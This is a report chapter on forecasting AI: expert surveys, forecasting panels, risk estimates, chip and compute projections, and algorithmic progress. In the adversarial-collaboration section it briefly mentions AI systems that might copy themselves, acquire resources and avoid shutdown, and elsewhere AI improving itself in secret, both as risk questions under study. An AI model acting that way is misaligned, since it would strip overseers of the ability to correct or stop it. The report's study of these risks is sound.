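The group's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Nearly all of the change came between the last two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey covered more venues than the earlier ones, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, because researchers from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else.

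### What a change of wording does

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when all *occupations* would become fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do them better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116, 69 years later than for all *tasks*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

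Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over especially late. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have pictured employers actually replacing staff, though the question was only about feasibility.

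A subtler change also had a large effect. The survey gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the rest years and asked for the probabilities. Answers to the first version implied a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second. The published date weights both equally because nobody knows which version is more accurate.

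Answers to questions about very unlikely events may depend even more on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Those who first saw examples of low-probability events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

These effects make any single date from a survey hard to defend. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative, and they clearly show that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Even the version of the question that produced later dates gave 34 years for all tasks in 2023, less than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

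### Foreign-policy experts on 2035

AI researchers have no special knowledge of treaties or great-power rivalry. Between April and June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, instead asked foreign-policy experts who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035 and how well countries would govern it. It received 362 responses and published its findings in July.

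Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports broad agreement on governance. More than 80 per cent of respondents expected it to be more fragmented than coherent. Only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI, and nearly 70 per cent expected leading AI companies to gain more political leverage from the technology than any other non-state group.

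The experts used a slider running from "2-3 actors" to "dozens of actors" to show how many they expected to build advanced AI. About 46 per cent chose the concentrated side and 54 per cent the diffused side, with only 10 per cent near the middle, so an average would have fallen where few experts had answered. Sixty-one per cent of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

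In its summary of the results, CFR suggests that the split reflects two views of the technology. One is that AI will keep improving mainly through larger models, more data and more computation, so few organisations will be able to afford the best systems. The other is that better algorithms or chips will make those systems cheap enough for many. This is plausible, but CFR did not ask respondents to explain this answer in its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*. It asked for reasoning only on a different question, about which of four possible worlds would be most stable. Brandt and Segal also mention that respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently, in which case part of the disagreement is about the word's meaning.

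The summary also reports that over 70 per cent of respondents see a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. But respondents rated how each of seven events would affect governance *if it happened*, not which was the most likely trigger. Over 70 per cent said an accident would make governance more coherent, and over 70 per cent said the same of a binding treaty.

CFR recruited respondents from its own members and from a network of foreign-policy institutes. Among those who gave demographic details, 84 per cent were based in North America and 41 per cent were at least 65 years old. Only 39 per cent rated their technical knowledge of AI at four or five out of five. The survey is therefore useful evidence of what the American foreign-policy establishment expects. It is less useful for judging what other governments expect, and it is a weak guide to whether advanced AI will become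 cheap to build.

### Standing panels

Two surveys may produce different results because they question different people. To address this, a 2019 survey of AI researchers returned to some of the people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their combined date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

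The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, now does this on a larger scale. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its panel, LEAP, which began with 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The experts answer a new set of questions every month for three years. LEAP also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

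The design addresses several objections to surveys. Panellists write down their reasons. Questions usually have precise thresholds, and the near-term ones can be settled while the panel is still running, so the organisers can check who was right. Economists and superforecasters bring knowledge that AI researchers may lack. Self-selection remains a problem, because few people are willing to answer questionnaires every month for three years.

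In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question for the first time. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). About 15 per cent of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than one. Two surveys of different people could not have shown these individual changes.

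The same wave included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median forecast for the date of that agreement, assuming it happened, was 2050.

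The median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the result. Combining it with the median 80 per cent probability of arrival this century gives a rough chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, by 2050. The chance reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. The 2050 date is also hard to compare with the 2047 of Grace and colleagues, whose definition included physical work and required machines to be cheaper than people.

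Panellists also forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For software tasks at 80 per cent success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the record would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance of it doing so by 2028.

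### When a panel's question goes wrong

Careful organisers can still misread their own questions. The original report on LEAP's first results presented one figure as the probability that experts gave to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the panel had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe what had happened.

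The share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" can differ widely from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panellist thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance of truly rapid progress. The panellist expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it if progress is slower, because people disagree about such things. The panellist's correct answer to LEAP's question is then 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 20, or 23.5 per cent. A reader who took that for the probability of rapid progress would overstate it almost fivefold. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

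Precise wording can also exclude events that readers might well expect a forecast to cover. In a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

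### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

Two people may disagree about AI's effects because they expect AI to reach different levels of capability. LEAP separates this source of disagreement from others by asking for forecasts under several levels of progress by 2030. In its slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

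The table gives the median expert's answers from the two waves of May to July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the forecasts on health.

| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2050 | 1% chance | 5% chance |
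| The same, by 2100 | 2% chance | 10% chance |
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

For most groups and scenarios, the median forecast for global life satisfaction stayed almost flat, at about 5.5 out of 10 in 2040. Many panellists noted that life satisfaction had hardly moved through a financial crisis and a pandemic, and some doubted that many people would share in the new wealth. On catastrophe, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a very large one.

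Even so, the table doesn't show that rapid progress causes these differences. A world with rapid progress by 2030 may differ in other ways, such as looser regulation, and panellists may have taken that into account.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Panels that seem to contradict each other may be forecasting different events. In late 2025, 272 AI experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the summary in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results within five years if current practices continued. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent.

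| Source | What the experts had to judge | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, within five years | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| LEAP | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event, by 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP | The death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2050 | 2% |
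| Grace and colleagues | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with no deadline | 5% |

Definitions explain much, but not all, of the difference. LEAP's smaller event requires far fewer deaths than the Delphi study's catastrophe and the same amount of financial damage. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031, which works out at an overall chance of roughly 16 per cent by 2031. If the Delphi study's 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the answers imply a lower figure, and "intangible harm" could cover a great deal. But judging 24 risks one at a time may also lead people to give each a noticeable probability without checking what the probabilities add up to.

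### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon do some of this work. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also cites an analysis from July suggesting that AI systems had matched superforecasters on one changing set of questions. Also in September, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard showing several leading models' forecasts of catastrophic risks.

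AI forecasters could help with framing effects because an organiser can ask them the same question in 50 different wordings without tiring anyone. However, their record, like that of human superforecasters, comes mostly from questions that resolve within months, so it gives only limited support to their forecasts for 2050.

### Finding out why experts disagree

Interviews are the simplest way to get at reasons. For *Deep limitations?* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies modern AI. She collected 40 limitations that they saw in it, and traced much of their disagreement to five open scientific questions:

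- **Abstraction:** can these systems form general concepts from particular examples?
- **Generalisation:** can they cope with situations unlike those in their training?
- **Explanatory models:** can they learn how the world works, beyond which things tend to occur together?
- **Planning:** will the ability to plan emerge without designers building it in?
- **Intervention:** can they learn about cause and effect by acting on the world?

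These questions are more useful to a horizon scanner than a date, because they show where to look for evidence. Since the interviews, the AI system Mythos has completed software tasks lasting three hours. That requires carrying out a long series of steps, so anyone who doubted that planning would emerge should now doubt it less. Cremer interviewed only 25 people, too few to estimate how common each view was. Cremer and Whittlestone later used the interviews to map the order in which advances might come.

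The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how much such evidence would change people's minds. At its 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters had disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. In a follow-up in April and May 2023, 22 people from the two sides worked together to find out why. Those concerned about AI were experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Many participants spent dozens of hours reading, debating and forecasting.

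They searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100. An example shows why such questions are hard to find. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 20 per cent, but would raise it to 26 per cent if evaluators found a dangerous ability in AI by 2030, which the participant considers 40 per cent likely. To be consistent, the participant must lower the estimate to 16 per cent if evaluators don't find it, because 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 per cent can barely go lower, so even an answer that favours the sceptic leaves the two about 16 percentage points apart.

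The real participants had much the same difficulty. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Their own forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

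The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a deeper difference in the two groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group considered how often the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had wiped out less intelligent ones. Their forecasts were closer when the question covered a longer period and a broader set of harms. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent.

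The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the dispute could not be explained by a lack of information or exposure to other views, since the participants had received plenty of both. That seems right for these 22 people, but they were not typical. The organisers had chosen them because they disagreed, and most had already thought hard about forecasting or AI. An official who has never considered the question might be much easier to persuade.

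In a more recent exchange, two sides found points of agreement without either having to give up its forecast. In April 2025 one group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and transform the world within a few years. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. In November the two sides co-wrote an article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

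They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it might still fail at some everyday tasks at the end of the decade. They also agreed that a system able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They therefore disagree mainly about whether such a system is near, and particularly about how much progress will speed up once AI does AI research.

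*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that a middle ground between the two positions is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand the other. Averaging their forecasts would only describe a future that neither side expects. But both sides want AI companies to be more open about their systems, independent auditors to check them, and governments to be able to notice if a company's AI starts rapidly improving itself in secret. A government could start on all three before it knows which side is right.

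## Measuring and projecting computing hardware

Many disagreements about the future of AI depend partly on how much computing power developers will have, which analysts can estimate without relying on people's opinions. Hardware is the easiest part of AI to map because a few companies make the chips, outsiders can count the chips, and a company that wants many more of them has to plan factories, buildings and power supplies years ahead.

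### Counting the chips

Nvidia supplies more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Nvidia relies mainly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips. Few companies can afford to compete with TSMC. A new chip factory cost about $14 billion in 2015, and Kyu notes in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* that the cost had been doubling every four years.

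In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI says it now tracks how many AI chips companies have sold, who owns them and who uses them. Its usual unit is the H100 equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, counting its share of cooling and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Many of OpenAI's chips are newer and do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows for this and arrives at 1.7 million H100 equivalents. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending and the rental price of chips gives a similar figure.

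The use of AI computing power is harder to measure than its ownership. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but about half of Google's share went to its cloud business, and its AI lab, DeepMind, shared the rest with internal systems such as those that recommend content.

Analysts can also forecast new capacity, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed the largest sites that companies planned to open by early 2028. It expected Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July. By November the site had about 1.5 million and was the largest known, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Companies can delay or cancel such plans, but outsiders can foresee few other developments in AI two years ahead.

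### How chip makers mapped their own future

Semiconductor companies began publishing a shared road-map decades before anyone counted AI chips. American companies had lost market share to Japan in the 1980s, and their trade association drew up the first road-map in 1992. In 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition* (2009) records that industry associations from all five regions sponsored the joint road-map.

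The road-map's purpose was to keep up with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years.

Robert Dennard's 1974 work on scaling explained how chip makers could keep this up. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 of their former size and lower the voltage in proportion, about twice as many transistors fit into the same area and the chip runs no hotter. With a rule this simple, the road-map's contributors could calculate what each future generation would need. Kyu's history shows how they worked:

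1. They set headline targets for the next 15 years, with a new generation of chips every three years. The 1994 edition had memory chips quadrupling in capacity each time, from 64 million bits in 1995 to 64 billion in 2010.
2. Groups of specialists worked out what the targets required in their own areas, such as printing patterns on the chip or packaging it.
3. The groups judged whether known technology could meet each requirement.
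4. They revised the whole road-map every two years and published smaller updates in between.

The tables marked a requirement in red if, in the words of an early edition, "Manufacturable solutions are not known". Engineers called these entries "red bricks". Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, also defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research and development.

Red entries showed where research had to start. The road-map's organisers expected companies to pay for work on the next two generations, and universities, government laboratories and industry consortia to lead on the most distant one. Progress could continue past a red entry. Around 2000, most of the red areas were no more than five years away, and chips kept improving.

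The international road-map's scope had expanded from conventional chips to whole systems and new kinds of electronic device by the time it ended in 2015. According to its website, the successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), began in May 2016 under the IEEE, an association of engineers. The IRDS published its latest update in 2025.

### Did the road-map cause the progress?

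Chip makers used the road-map to decide what to work on, so its accuracy may not show that its authors were good at predicting.

The historian Cyrus Mody argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that Moore's Law gives chip suppliers a shared target. Making a chip takes many steps, and different companies supply the tools and materials for each. A company that builds a machine for printing smaller patterns will waste its money if nobody has developed the materials to go with it. The shared target gives every supplier a reason to think the others will be ready, and executives keep to the schedule because they believe their partners and rivals will too.

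*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) likewise says that the law has become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Van Gerven reports in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that Moore himself came to think the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry".

Mody also gives the opposing view, held by the writer Kevin Kelly, that the trend lies in the materials and people can do little to speed it up. Moore's law had held for about 25 years before the first road-map, which counts in Kelly's favour. But companies could have treated the law itself as their target during those years, so this shows only that they didn't need a road-map.

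The road-map's misses are more useful evidence. The table compares the dates in the 1994 edition with those Kyu gives for microprocessors. The comparison is rough because the road-map's dates were for memory chips.

| Smallest feature on the chip | Date in the 1994 road-map | Date microprocessors reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 micrometres | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 micrometres | 2001 | October 1999 |
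| 0.13 micrometres | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 micrometres | 2007 | May 2004 (0.09) |
| 0.07 micrometres | 2010 | January 2006 (0.065) |

Companies beat the schedule by three or four years, so they were not simply following it. They may have treated it as a minimum, since each wanted to be ahead of the others.

The industry fell far short of another target. Kahng's slides show that the 2001 edition projected clock speeds of about 20 gigahertz by 2016, but Kyu puts later processors at a little over 3 gigahertz. Dennard's rule had stopped working, and faster chips ran too hot. Sharing the target across the industry did not solve this problem. The likeliest explanation of the whole record is that a shared road-map helps companies make advances that physics allows but cannot remove physical limits. Kyu adds that the road-map guided decisions without specifying what research companies should carry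 out, and that there has been little study of its impact.

Projections of AI computing could also be partly self-fulfilling, because chip makers and electricity companies build more when they expect demand to grow. The effect is probably weaker, though, because outside analysts make many of these projections by extending past trends, and nobody has agreed to meet them.

### The growth of training computation

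Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The total is a simple product:

training computation = number of chips × maximum calculations per second per chip × seconds × share of the maximum achieved

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, or about 6.2 million seconds. Each chip could do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so together they could have done at most about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The training run used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 40 per cent of that maximum.

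The computation used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a range of four to six times. In an analysis of leading AI models since 2018, Epoch AI separated the sources of growth:

| Source of growth | Increase each year |
|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times |

Multiplying these three growth rates gives 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41, or about 3.6 times a year. After one year of this growth, a run like Llama's would use 27,000 chips, each 1.41 times as fast, for 110 days, for a total of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's direct estimate of the trend in the same analysis was higher, at about 4.2 times a year. The two differ because some models have missing figures. Among models with all three figures, the product grew by about 4.3 times a year.

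Longer runs cannot contribute forever, because if a run takes too long, a rival can start later with better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months and expects developers to reach it around 2027. They may stop lengthening runs sooner, since Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) cites reports that the largest runs had settled at around two months. Without longer runs, growth would fall to 2.4 times a year (1.69 × 1.41) unless developers added chips faster.

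Projected dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run 400 times larger, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would arrive in spring 2029 if training compute grew fivefold a year, in late 2029 if it grew fourfold, and in 2032 if it grew 2.4-fold. The starting point is also uncertain, because companies no longer publish these figures for most leading models and some may have trained larger ones in private.

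### What could stop the growth before 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined four physical limits and estimated the largest training run each would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Why it matters | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Data centres need plants and power lines that take years to build | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | Packaging and fast memory are in short supply | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
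| Data | Larger models need more material to learn from | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | Chips have to wait for one another's results | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking all four together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power was likely to become the tightest limit.

Llama's 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts of power. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. If runs do not get longer, it would need 17 gigawatts.

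Later estimates fall mostly between those two. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That August, Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, put the figure at about 10 gigawatts.

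The largest data centres now approach one gigawatt. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, expects a total capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts by 2027, so a 10-gigawatt training run would take most or all of its capacity that year. The run would almost certainly have to span several sites. Building gas and solar plants can take under two years, but long-distance power lines typically take about ten, and local opposition can also delay data centres.

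**Chips.** A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs nearly 20 million H100 equivalents. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must total about 100 million. That looked distant in 2024, but by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million, triple the total a year earlier. At that pace, the total would pass 100 million in mid-2027.

Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter may be slowing. It was about sixfold in 2023 and has been 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia releases its next chips.

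Running models also takes chips away from training them. The 2024 analysis assumed that a company could devote about 80 per cent of its AI computing power to training, but *AI in 2030* suggests that running models had been taking 60 to 80 per cent. That would shrink the largest possible training run by a factor of two to four, equivalent to less than a year of growth at the current rate.

**Data.** The largest known training sets in 2024 contained about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, while the searchable web held about 500 trillion. Developers usually increase a model's size in proportion to its training data, so using 30 times more text would mean a model 30 times larger and about 900 times more computation, or 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Text alone would not be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

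*AI in 2030* warns that developers could use up public text before 2027, but expects images, video and AI-generated data to fill the gap. To train its R1 model to reason, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided data, from which the model generated trillions more. Such training works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. *Slowdown After 2028* is more doubtful, suggesting that such training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has.

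Training processes data in batches, and each batch must finish before the next can start, so communication delays between data centres limit the size of a run. If developers linked data centres across the United States in a loop of 11,000 kilometres of optical fibre, two trips around it would take 0.11 seconds, which allows about 240 million batches in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance is not the main obstacle.

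Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) found that moving data between chips begins to limit training runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger batches might solve the problem, and developers may find out quite soon. If Meta used all of its Hyperion data center for a single nine-month run, with chips working as efficiently as they did for Llama, the run would reach about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

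Money may run short before any of these. The top developers' computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so their share keeps rising. If the top two now use 20 per cent, they will use about 80 per cent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that spending on chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year to keep up the fourfold pace. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that, without a transformative commercial success, funding cannot sustain the pace beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050. Neither source predicts that progress will stop, since companies would still have enormous numbers of chips and could keep improving their methods.

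### What chip counts leave out

Readers cannot predict what a model will be able to do just from how much computation its developer will have. *AI in 2030* projected abilities by extending scores on existing tests, which works only for tasks where models have started to improve. Its example of a task without much improvement was proving a substantial new theorem unaided. Little more than a year later, AI systems had proved major open conjectures, which readers could not have predicted from the projected number of chips.

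Forecasters can misjudge hardware if they count only the calculations it can perform. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. Someone who tracked only raw capacity would have badly underestimated how many agents companies could run.

A different kind of chip could change these limits. If the optical chips described in the conservation scientists' scan needed a tenth of the power, a 10-gigawatt training run would need one gigawatt, and electricity would no longer be the tightest limit. Outsiders would probably have some warning, because manufacturers would first have to build production lines and sell the chips.

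Hardware counts might provide no warning of a training method that needs less computation, because a company could adopt it on the chips it already owns. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for any given result, but they have not slowed the growth in computation so far, as developers have used the computation saved to train more capable models.

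## Measuring algorithmic progress and AI capabilities

Outsiders cannot count improvements in algorithms the way they can count chips, so they have to infer progress from its results. They can compare how much computation different models needed to reach the same score, or test what the newest models can do.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method reaches the same score as an old one with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines efficiency with hardware:

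effective compute = physical computation × gain in algorithmic efficiency

If a developer trains a model with four times as much computation as last year, using a method that is three times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 (4 × 3). The new model should perform about as well as one trained with last year's method on 12 times last year's computation.

The best-known estimate of efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of past language models and fitted a statistical model relating performance to size, training data and date. They credited better algorithms with any improvement that size and data could not explain. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines cannot explain.

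On this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Training computation has been growing about fivefold a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, would have grown about 14-fold a year.

This method's weakness is that the unexplained part can include things other than algorithms. Developers with the most computation often also have the best methods, which makes their effects hard to separate. A 2025 reanalysis suggested that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress to about a tenth of its original size.

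### A few large gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual innovations behind the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues had put at about 22,000 times. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same score. Most components made training less than twice as efficient. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older design, made it only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so combining published improvements this way will probably overestimate progress.

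Gundlach and colleagues found much more of the gain when they compared designs at different scales. Before the transformer, many language models used a design called long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

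The second large gain came from dividing computation differently between model size and training data. In 2020 influential results encouraged developers to spend extra computation mainly on larger models. In 2022 other researchers showed that developers should increase training data in equal proportion to model size. By 2023 this change had produced a further 3.7-fold gain, and all the remaining innovations in the analysis had produced a 2.6-fold gain. The three gains multiply to a total of about 3,400-fold. The two large changes account for 88 per cent of that total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

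Ho and colleagues had considered whether algorithms might help more at larger scales, but the effect looked negligible in their data, so they left it out of their main model. Controlled experiments are better evidence than a collection of past models that differ in many ways at once. But the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 405 billion in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. A better-tuned LSTM might also lower that figure. Gundlach and colleagues leave a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, and their analysis stops before developers began training models to reason step by step.

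If efficiency gains depend on scale, effective compute has no single value. In one example, a developer trains ever larger transformers of the same improved type. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but the gain over ordinary transformers stays at two times, which is a growth rate of zero. A published growth rate therefore means little unless the analyst names the baseline.

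*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this dependence, in which A is the level of algorithms and T is training computation:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A is 10 and T is 2, capability is 4. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, but then raising T to 10 brings capability to 100. If progress worked this way, a much better algorithm could go almost unused until developers had enough chips. The same work also raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms suited to large scales *because* they expected to have more computation every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms, and progress might slow less than the formula implies.

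The main danger for a horizon scanner is that a smooth average can hide rare jumps. Suppose efficiency improves by 10 per cent a year for nine years and 50-fold in the tenth. The average improvement is about 1.6-fold a year, so an analyst who projected it forward would be too optimistic in most years and would badly underestimate the next jump.

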